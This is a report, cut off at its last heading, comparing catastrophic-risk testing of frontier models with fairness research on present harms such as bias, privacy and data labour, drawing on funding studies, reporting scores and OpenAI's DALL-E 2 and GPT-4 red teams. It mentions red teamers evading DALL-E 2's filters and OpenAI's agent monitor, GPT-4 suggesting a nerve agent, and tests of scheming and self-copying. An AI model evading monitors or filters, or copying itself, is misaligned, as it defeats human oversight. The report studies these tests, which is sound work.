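# Including AI ethics and present-harms researchers in frontier model testing

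## The testers and the two research communities

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In frontier testing, a company's own staff and a few outside organizations test such a model before its release, and often afterwards, to inform decisions about release or safeguards. Several of the best-known outside testers aim to reduce catastrophic risks, which are possible very large-scale harms such as AI-assisted weapons, severe cyberattacks or loss of human control. Critics object that this kind of testing neglects present harms that deployed AI systems already cause or enable, such as discrimination, privacy loss, poor working conditions, fraud and emotional harm. They want the testing to include fairness and accountability researchers, often called the AI ethics community, who study bias, power and responsibility in AI systems.

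### What frontier testing consists of

The developer tests its own model first (first-party testing). It often works from a frontier safety framework, a public document that names dangerous abilities and commits the company to certain steps if a model acquires them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The frameworks differ in name and structure, but *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) describes them as converging on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control. The developer tests how close the model comes to the framework's thresholds, but the results can be inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would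 help novices develop weapons.

Some tests consist of fixed tasks with a score. In others, known as red teaming, people look for a model's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. Red teaming can also target the safeguards around a model. According to METR's *Updates*, in 2026 one employee each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities.

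In third-party testing, an outside body tests the model on terms that the developer largely sets. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it writes before answering) and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR then began running the model on a suite of software tasks. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary before it was published.

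When the developer releases a model, it reports its tests and safeguards in a document called a system card, which often includes results from outside testers. The Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, lists seven system cards that feature Apollo's evaluations, from OpenAI's o1 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### Who the outside testers are

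METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became independent in late 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. METR's access has since widened beyond single releases. For the Frontier Risk Report, which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

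Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. An early hiring notice on the Effective Altruism Forum gave Apollo's primary objective as minimising catastrophic risks from AI systems that may deceive. Apollo tested o1 before release in 2024. According to *About Apollo*, it is now a public benefit corporation, and it has announced a pilot in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

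Governments also test frontier models. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, names CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain as testers. It identifies the European Union's AI Office as the first regulator with binding powers over these models, starting in August 2026.

### Where the two communities came from

The existential-risk community consists of researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines exceeded human intelligence. Institutions followed, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price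 and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up in 2012 (*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, 2019). The same paper's timeline includes Elon Musk's later gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on beneficial AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) adds the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016 and the Asilomar conference of January 2017, whose principles several thousand AI researchers signed.

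In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into an engineering programme. Its five problems included reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats existential risk as a moral priority. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which came from the AI safety community, openly stated that it would "neglect many non-existential safety and social issues". Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues later studied the community as ethnographers, through its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises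 their finding that close-knit networks and a shared jargon gave the group influence, at the risk of everyone thinking alike.

Fairness and accountability research has older roots, in technology ethics and in science and technology studies. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write that it gained momentum when AI systems in real use began to cause visible, documented harms. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that the error rates of commercial face-analysis software varied by gender and skin colour. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra care. The AI Now Institute opened in November 2017, and the field's two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018.

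### What each side counts as harm

Fairness and accountability researchers see harm as something that happens to particular people because of how an organisation builds and uses a system, so they think examining the model alone cannot reveal it. AI safety researchers start from the model and what it might do. AI safety is the wider technical field that includes the existential-risk community, but many AI safety researchers do not share that community's main concern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that concerns such as algorithmic management at work, data collection without consent and the lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost entirely in ethics papers. Catastrophic risk, tampering with a system's reward signal and collusion between AI agents appeared almost entirely in safety papers. Papers in both fields raised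 concerns about opaque models, weak benchmarks, poor governance and, increasingly, malicious use.

Silva and Oduro measured the difference by having language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 77.8% of ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 11.3% of safety papers. Part of this gap comes from the coding rules, which did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. Those rules do not affect the figures on evidence. Studies of human subjects appeared in 10.5% of ethics papers and 1.1% of safety papers, and audits appeared in 4.9% and 0.4%.

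The difference matters more as safety research grows relative to ethics research. In the same data, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 and overtook ethics, which rose from 318 to 1,213. The difference also extends to company policy, where most frontier safety frameworks have no threshold for discriminatory harm. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions.

### How far apart the two fields are

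Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the ones whose main topic was neither, which left 6,442. They then linked every two authors who had written a paper together and found that 83.1% of the links joined people from the same community. They take this to mean that over four in five collaborations occur between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

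Their own table does not support that reading. An author counts as pure safety or pure ethics if all the keywords in their papers come from one list, and as mixed otherwise. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, of whom 27.0% are pure safety, 22.0% pure ethics and 51.0% mixed. Yet the calculation allows for only two camps. Suppose there are 100 links between the camps. The reported same-camp shares, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, then imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 same-camp links out of 591, or 83.1%. Links to a third, mixed group would have lowered this overall share.

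The calculation cannot have left out the mixed authors either, because the figure would then be 100%. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot share a paper, since its keywords would have to come only from the safety list and only from the ethics list. Most likely the calculation assigned each mixed author to the side they leaned towards, though the paper does not describe this step. If so, 83.1% is the share of links that connect people who lean the same way, many of whom have published on both sides. Some of that similarity is automatic, because a shared paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it.

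The keywords are also imprecise. "Explainability", "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, and "transparency" is on the ethics list. When Roytburg and Miller tried the lists on 225 hand-labelled papers, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, and human annotators agreed with it over 90% of the time, but the camp labels still came from keyword counts. Silva and Oduro re-sorted 4,317 of the same papers under a narrower definition of safety, close to that of the frontier safety frameworks. Their labels matched the original ones for 81.1% of the ethics papers but only 27.3% of the safety papers. Most of the rest were reclassified as general machine learning or as reliability, such as the robustness of narrow systems. So the safety camp in Roytburg and Miller's study is mostly not the existential-risk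 community.

The division between the two communities is complicated by distances within the ethics community. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random, but only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs. On this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Researchers do seem to write mostly with others who share their leaning, but the study cannot establish how strong this tendency is.

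Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers discuss, using 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly it addresses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. They counted a score of 3 or 4 as high and sorted the papers into four modes by whether they scored high or low on each scale.

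| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Does not take up the other field's concerns in substance | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Places both fields' concerns side by side without examining the tensions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Sets out the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |
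| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Tries to discredit the other field | 32 |

The 95.4% figure measures a lack of discussion, whatever the reason for it, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage. It counts a paper on bias in hiring software that has no particular reason to discuss loss of control the same way as a paper whose authors avoid the subject on purpose. Passing mentions are fairly common, since 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field at least once. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. On 272 papers that the two researchers checked themselves, their agreement with the model was at first modest (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. None of this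 could bring 95.4% down to anything near half. Sustained discussion between the fields is rare, and ethics papers are about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%).

Bo and colleagues also found signs of a divide when they surveyed 93 people in both fields and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than others did and to collaborate less across disciplines. The team recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the divide may well be wider elsewhere.

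### From separate fields to separate tests

Distance between authors does not show that anyone tests models badly. Conference papers are also a poor source of information about frontier testing, because testers publish largely in system cards and on their own websites. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data, 11 dealt mainly with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 13 with auditing and third-party evaluation. Settling the dispute over who should test therefore requires evidence from actual tests, and the dispute involves two separate questions.

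Whether frontier testing neglects present harms is a separate question from whether including fairness and accountability researchers would help. The first question reflects what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that attention to unlikely but enormous risks draws talent and money away from harms that people already suffer. Doubt about the second comes partly from what they call the scoping argument, that calls for justice or inclusivity may be too general for an engineer to act on. Fairness and accountability researchers might also bring narrow assumptions of their own. It is quite possible that testing neglects present harms but that others, such as clinicians or fraud investigators, are better placed to find them.

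A case in which such people took part, or could have, bears on the dispute only through the answers to three questions:

- What did the testers find?
- Was it a new finding, that is, a problem that the testers already involved had not found?
- Did it have a release effect, meaning a change to the model, its safeguards or its launch that the developer made because of the finding?

The additional safeguards of 2025 were a release effect of testing for catastrophic risks. For present harms, the third question is often the hardest to answer because the developer decides what to change and usually gives the only account of why.

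## Two counts of what is tested and by whom

Critics of frontier testing claim that the existential-risk community dominates it and that it neglects present harms. Two studies presented in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, allow a partial check of each claim. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies which organisations ran and paid for the evaluations in system cards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scores how much detail developers and outsiders publish about seven social effects of AI models, including bias, privacy and the working conditions of data labellers.

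### Who runs the tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations from 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of them, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, an average of a little over two per card. Even if organisations from the existential-risk community had run every outside evaluation, they would have run less than a third of the total.

Their share of outside testing is probably larger. There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in several developers' system cards. Apollo Research, for example, appears in seven cards from several developers. A handful of organisations with similar concerns can therefore influence what outsiders look for in several companies' models.

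A count of evaluations gives a single benchmark score the same weight as an investigation lasting weeks. It also doesn't show who chose the topics, and the existential-risk community has influenced that choice even in companies' internal tests. METR prototyped the approach on which many developers built their frontier safety frameworks, and most of those frameworks have no threshold for discriminatory harm. The claim of dominance is therefore weak as a description of who does the testing, but stronger as a description of which dangers can delay a release.

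Outside testers differ in how freely they can choose what to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". A tester with that task starts from the developer's list of risks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the freedom to choose which risks to test as one benefit of independence. A tester needs that freedom to add bias or working conditions to the list, although government testers must stay within the remit their government sets.

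### Who pays for outside tests

A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds outside evaluations. According to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, and some evaluators take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The sources include companies and governments, so concentrated funding is not necessarily existential-risk funding.

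Evaluators' published donor lists are mixed. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which are close to the existential-risk community. It also thanks the AI Security Institute and general-purpose foundations such as Pew and Packard, and its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR accepts no money from AI companies or from the employees of frontier companies, though it uses significant amounts of free model access. METR names its donors without giving amounts, so the list doesn't show how much of its budget depends on donors whose main concern is existential risk.

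Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, does publish the amounts of its grants. Its *Support Us* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, worth about $47.8 million in total. Nearly half came from one grant in October 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, grew out of effective altruism and is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. But much of what Epoch measures is general ability, so a grant from such a funder does not always pay for a test of catastrophic risk.

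Funders also influence which tests are possible. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on evaluations, it warned that outside evaluators faced significant limits on access and that tighter security would make access harder. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one donor. The proposal describes the fund's mandate in terms of advancing the science of AI safety, and the fund would pay for tests of present harms only if its managers included them in that mandate.

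### How Reuel and colleagues scored the reports

The second claim, that testing neglects present harms, requires evidence about which topics the tests cover. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 release reports, each containing everything a developer published about a model's tests at launch. The reports come from more than 50 developers, including universities and makers of image generators, so many of the models were never frontier models. The team then added 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards by outsiders.

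They looked for seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- the labour of people who label data and moderate content

Fraud and emotional harm have no category of their own, so the survey covers only some present harms. For each topic, a report received a score from 0 to 3:

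| Score | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the topic, or only a generic one |
| 1 | A vague statement, for example that the developer checks for bias or that the model may show it |
| 2 | A concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method |
| 3 | Enough about the method and context for a reader to understand the result |

For environmental and financial costs, the team adapted these rules to give a 1 for technical details that would let a reader estimate the cost.

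The scale measures how much detail a developer publishes, not how much it tests. A company that tested for bias for months but published nothing would score 0, while one that carefully described a single small test could score 3, even if its model failed. An interviewee who designs models at a company told the team that sensitive content "gets very intensive evaluation", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet those two companies' release reports average only 1.29 and 1.33 on that topic.

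The team also looked at reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute but left them out of the data because they covered subjects such as biosecurity. The scores therefore cannot show whether developers publish more about weapons than about bias. Those three testers presumably reported no substantial results on bias or privacy, since the team would otherwise have included their reports.

### What the averages compare

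Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64 in the version of the paper revised for ICML. The averages were 0.72 and 2.62 in the November 2025 version. In a regression that controlled for provider, country, sector, openness and year, the odds of a higher score were about 9 to 105 times lower for developers than for outsiders on six of the seven topics. The seventh, labour, had too little data for a reliable estimate.

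Much of this gap comes from the way the team found its sources. The team scored each developer's release report on all seven topics, with a 0 for each one it did not mention. It found outside papers by searching for terms such as "bias" or "privacy", and a paper on bias that gave no method would probably not have passed peer review. The outside average therefore measures how thoroughly researchers report on a topic they have chosen to study. If topics that no outsider studied count as 0, the outside average for Anthropic's models falls to 1.66, still above the 0.51 for Anthropic's own release reports.

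The developers' figure of 0.77 also seems too high for the documents that accompany a launch. Weighting the paper's quarterly averages by the number of models gives about 0.56 for the 186 release reports. The 0.77 probably includes results that developers published later. The 191 later scores would need to average about 2.2 to raise the overall average to 0.77, given the 1,302 scores from release reports. That would fit Reuel and colleagues' observation that developers' later reports tend to be more comprehensive, so developers evidently can report in detail but mostly do not at launch.

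The share of developers' reports that mention data and moderation labour changed more between the versions, from 12.12% in November 2025 to 8.06% in the revision. The new figure is safer to use because it matches 15 of 186 reports, whereas the old one does not match any whole number of them. The earlier version had only spot checks on the scoring, but for the revision two people independently scored 390 items. They gave the same score to 333 and differed by more than one point on 15.

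### What frontier developers report

The averages for individual companies are more relevant to frontier testing than those for all 186 reports. The table leaves out environmental and financial costs. Its last row comes from the paper's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models.

| Developer (release reports) | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
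| OpenAI (17) | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Google (15) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic (9) | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Meta (8) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| xAI (3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All developers (186) | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Four of the five companies publish more about bias and sensitive content than the average developer does, although a typical report contains somewhere between a vague statement and a bare result. The fifth, xAI, has no points on any topic. The complaint that frontier developers neglect a subject is much better supported for privacy and labour than for bias and sensitive content.

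#### Bias

Reporting on bias fell sharply, then rose in the third quarter of 2025, the last quarter in the data. The 56 models released between July 2023 and June 2024 averaged 0.91, and the 77 released over the next four quarters averaged 0.36. The average then rose to 1.09, but that quarter had only 11 models, and four detailed reports could produce that average even if the other seven models had no reporting on bias. The data don't include the system cards of 2026.

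Quarterly averages also depend on which developers release models that quarter. American developers average 1.09 on bias and Chinese developers 0.25, so a quarter with many Chinese releases will look worse even if no company has changed its practice. Comparisons within one company avoid this problem, and they still show a decline. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the data. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. The decline was therefore probably real, but it is too early to tell whether the recovery will last.

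#### Privacy

Of the 186 release reports, 154 contain no evaluation of privacy, including all 22 from the second quarter of 2025. Only one of Anthropic's nine reports earned a point for privacy, and the other eight earned none.

Researchers can test a model's privacy by trying to make it reproduce personal information from its training data, or by trying to work out whether a particular person's record was in that data. Outsiders had published six privacy evaluations of Anthropic's models, with an average score of 2.0, compared with 101 evaluations on sensitive content, so outside researchers have only partly filled this gap.

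#### Data and moderation labour

People who label training data or moderate content often work for contractors, for low pay, and some of them look at disturbing material all day. A developer could report how many labellers it used, in which countries, for which tasks and on what terms. Only 15 of the 186 release reports touched on the subject, and none of the 33 from April to September 2025 did. Outsiders make up for at least some of what developers leave out on every other topic, but Reuel and colleagues found almost nothing from outsiders on labour.

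### Why developers leave these topics out

The team interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 to learn the reasons. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The team found them through its contacts and their referrals, so the interviewees' views may not be typical of the industry.

Several people said companies have little incentive to run these evaluations. The model designer said that companies often run them only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The designer also said that bias was not a priority and that the company downplayed it given the political climate. A university researcher said sensitive content gets more attention because companies worry about their reputation and offensive output fits their usual way of managing risk, while the consequences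 of bias or unequal performance are less obvious to them.

Others pointed to practical difficulties. The university researcher called bias "very contextual" and said there were no evaluations for it. An employee of a French company said that designing new methods takes a lot of time, and a non-profit employee mentioned a shortage of research staff. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and labour, which they think lack reliable methods.

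That explanation is not very convincing for labour. Counting workers and stating what they earn requires record-keeping more than research, and the paper lists existing standards, such as the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Environmental reporting also supports the incentive explanation. Developers' reporting on energy use and emissions declined significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Reuel and colleagues take the earlier reports as evidence that developers can provide such figures when they want to. Someone at a Canadian company told the team that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that firms stayed silent to avoid looking bad.

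### Whether a division of labour answers the complaint

A defender of current practice could accept these figures and still see nothing wrong. Outsiders can test a released model for bias with the same access as any customer, and they already do so in detail. Catastrophic risks are different, because a warning that comes after the catastrophe is worthless. METR argues that the world needs early warnings because events "could unfold too quickly for people to respond once danger is obvious". On this view, time and access before a release are scarce, so outside testers should use them to look for irreversible harms and leave bias to the many researchers who can study it afterwards.

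The argument is persuasive for harms that depend on how people use a model. A test for bias in hiring, for example, has to make assumptions about what employers will ask the model to do, which nobody knows for certain before release. Reuel and colleagues themselves left effects such as inequality and loss of trust out of their survey because these depend on where and how a model is deployed. Fairness researchers may well learn more about such effects after release than before.

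But the harm also starts at launch. People who lose a job offer or have their personal data exposed in the first months gain nothing from a study that appears a year later. Such delays are common even when the developer does the work. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results for it a year and a half later. Reuel and colleagues note that by the time late results arrive, a model may already be in wide use, and customers have chosen it without that information.

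A late finding also gives critics less leverage. Before launch, a developer can hold a model back while it fixes a problem. Afterwards, it has customers who rely on the model and a successor in training. It can still change the model or its safeguards if it runs the model on its own servers, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall any copies others may have made. Seven of Meta's eight releases in the survey were open in this way. The claim that outsiders can deal with bias later is much weaker for open models, because outsiders can find a problem but nobody can fix it in every copy.

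The division also depends on someone paying outsiders to keep testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which is mainly about Africa, argues that project grants can produce good single evaluations but not the permanent capacity needed to keep testing a model as it is updated. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power. Most permanent capacity is in a few rich countries. Outside researchers also prefer to test popular models, which is why Reuel and colleagues found that most evaluations were of American models, followed by Chinese ones. A less popular model may harm people for years before any outsider tests it.

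Some people who fear extinction reject the other half of the division of labour, the idea that tests before release are early enough for catastrophic risks. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay from within the AI safety community, objects that evaluators let companies continue until someone proves a particular system dangerous, although many forecasts put the greatest risk during development rather than deployment. METR has already begun to examine companies' internal models. If catastrophic risks call for testing throughout development, the weeks before a launch matter less for them than this division of labour implies, and keeping other testers out of those weeks is harder to justify.

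The most serious difficulty is that some facts are available only to developers. Outsiders cannot learn from a model's answers how many people labelled its training data or what they earned. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* offers nine criteria for assigning evaluations to governments, companies or third parties, and lists conflicts of interest and the need for information among the main challenges. Evaluations of labour conditions face both, because the company that has the information could be embarrassed by an unfavourable report.

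An auditor with access to company records could resolve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders check developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Extending such audits to working conditions would require the developer's consent or a law. A fairness researcher with ordinary access to the model before launch might find bias that the usual testers had missed, but would need to see the contracts to learn what the labellers are paid.

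## Fairness researchers on OpenAI's early red teams, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI included fairness researchers in the outside red teams for at least three models before launch: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model GPT-4, and GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. In each case, testing revealed bias or unequal treatment, and OpenAI made some changes in response. It is harder to establish which changes the bias findings caused and whether the researchers could have insisted on any of them.

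### DALL-E 2

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's external red teaming from the launch of DALL-E 2, a specialized model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into an image. In February 2022, about two months before the first users gained access, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022).

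The system had picked up stereotypes from millions of captioned images on the internet. The prompt "CEO" produced only white-looking men in suits, while "nurse" and "personal assistant" produced women. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* took these examples from OpenAI's preview materials. Neither article separates the outsiders' findings from those of OpenAI's staff. AI ethicists had warned about such stereotypes for years, so the findings were probably not new.

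OpenAI's staff found at least one bias that they had caused. They filtered sexual images out of the training data, partly because such images could harm women, and the model then produced fewer images of women in general. They countered this by giving the remaining images different weights in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reported that the filter had shifted the frequency of the words "woman" and "man" by 14% and 6%, and that the reweighting cut both shifts to about 1%.

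OpenAI made several other changes in 2022, for different reasons:

| Change | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger defences against sexually explicit images | Before launch | Red teamers had got past the existing ones |
| Preview for about 400 trusted users | April | The red team's advice |
| Request not to share realistic faces | By May | Bias |
| Block on uploads of realistic faces and on likenesses of public figures | By June | Deception |
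| Permission to share realistic faces | June | The new safeguards against deception |
| More varied people in images | July | Bias |

The red teaming clearly affected the release through the first two changes. OpenAI strengthened its defences before launch after red teamers evaded them with what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms. It also followed the red team's suggestion to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI had been less strict with the text generator GPT-3, letting vetted companies use it commercially despite knowing that it associated Muslims with violence. But Vox does not link the advice specifically to bias, and a small preview also limits pornography and faked news photographs.

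#### The limit on faces

According to a May 2022 WIRED article, several red teamers advised OpenAI to release the system without the ability to generate faces. OpenAI instead let early users generate realistic faces but asked them not to share the images. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) wrote that OpenAI limited sharing because it was still working to understand the system's biases, and that it believed the limit had reduced the harm.

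OpenAI lifted its limit on faces on 21 June 2022 for a different reason. In an email to testers quoted by Vice, the company credited two new safeguards against deceptive images. DALL-E 2 now rejected requests for the likeness of any public figure, and it no longer accepted uploaded photographs of faces for generating similar ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reported that OpenAI had restricted faces because it feared fraud.

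The limit may well have been meant to address both deepfakes and stereotypes, since OpenAI's April documents warned about both. But the company had publicly justified it as a protection against bias, and removed it the month before it had a fix for bias. Safeguards against impersonating celebrities do not reduce the chance that an image of a CEO will show a white man.

#### The July fix and its side effects

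The fix applied to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the fix. If that compares the share of users who said so before and after, the earlier share was at most one in twelve, or about 8%. The later share could be anything up to 100%, so the figure does not show how well the fix worked. OpenAI said that early users who flagged biased images had helped inform the fix, and did not mention the red team.

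OpenAI did not say at first that DALL-E 2 was adding words to people's prompts, and users worked it out from the system's mistakes. When Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding a sign, without specifying the text, the system drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". In New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the fix a "sticking plaster". Google later drew much heavier criticism over its own attempt at diversity in Gemini's image generator.

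The fix was also narrow. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) found that prompts about occupations now produced people with a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features, but that many other stereotypes remained. The paper suggested that OpenAI had dealt with occupations because computer scientists who study bias had studied those most. Its evidence is a set of striking examples from the first page of results, so it cannot show how common the remaining stereotypes were. If the paper is right about the cause, fairness research influenced both what OpenAI fixed and what it overlooked.

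### GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. The *GPT-4 System Card* lists 13 main fields of expertise, including fairness, alignment research (work on making AI systems act as intended), chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risks. Fairness and alignment researchers therefore took part in the same exercise. The red team included Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language in AI models, and Roya Pakzad, who founded the human rights nonprofit Taraaz.

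Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen members and found that each had spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model. Most earned about $100 an hour. At 10 to 40 hours each, 50 people would have spent 500 to 2,000 hours in total. An even split among the 13 fields would give fairness roughly 40 to 150 hours, or one to four weeks of full-time work for one person.

#### What the testers found

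Pakzad wrote prompts in English and Farsi to look for gendered answers, racial preferences and religious bias, particularly about head coverings. She found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities, even in later versions of GPT-4. She also found that the model invented names, numbers and events more often in Farsi than in English.

The result on invented facts is the best candidate for a new finding. OpenAI knew that GPT-4 performed worse in some languages, but the system card's section on invented facts only compares the model with GPT-3.5 and gives no results by language. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later became independent, was testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and would have had no reason to ask questions in Farsi. Still, this finding depended on Pakzad's knowledge of Farsi. A chemist who spoke the language might have noticed the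 same thing, though they probably would not have thought to ask about head coverings.

Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, told Murgia that GPT-4 sometimes gave prejudiced answers about particular groups and "acted like a white person talking to me". Sap found that the model's portrayals of men and women reflected existing social disparities. He also tried hard to make it recommend conversion therapy, including by posing as a religious person, but it kept pushing back. He thought OpenAI had done a good job of removing overt toxicity.

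#### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI confirmed in the system card that the launched model still reinforced social biases. Some versions had hedged when a tester asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Its main remedy was to train the model to refuse certain requests, and the examples it published show mixed results. The early version wrote jokes about a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair, and the launch version refused. But the launch version still agreed to help with a program that rates people's attractiveness by race and gender, adding only a warning.

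OpenAI warned that refusals can make bias worse, for example if a model refuses to insult one group but agrees to insult another. Refusals were the main remedy, but they could not address much of what Pakzad found, such as invented facts in answers to Farsi speakers.

The red team's chemistry work had a clearer effect on the release than its bias work. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, and OpenAI used the finding to stop such answers before the launch. Murgia reports that OpenAI retrained the model on the red team's findings in general, so the bias findings probably had some effect too, but no published source connects a particular change to a fairness researcher's result.

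#### What the team was likely to miss

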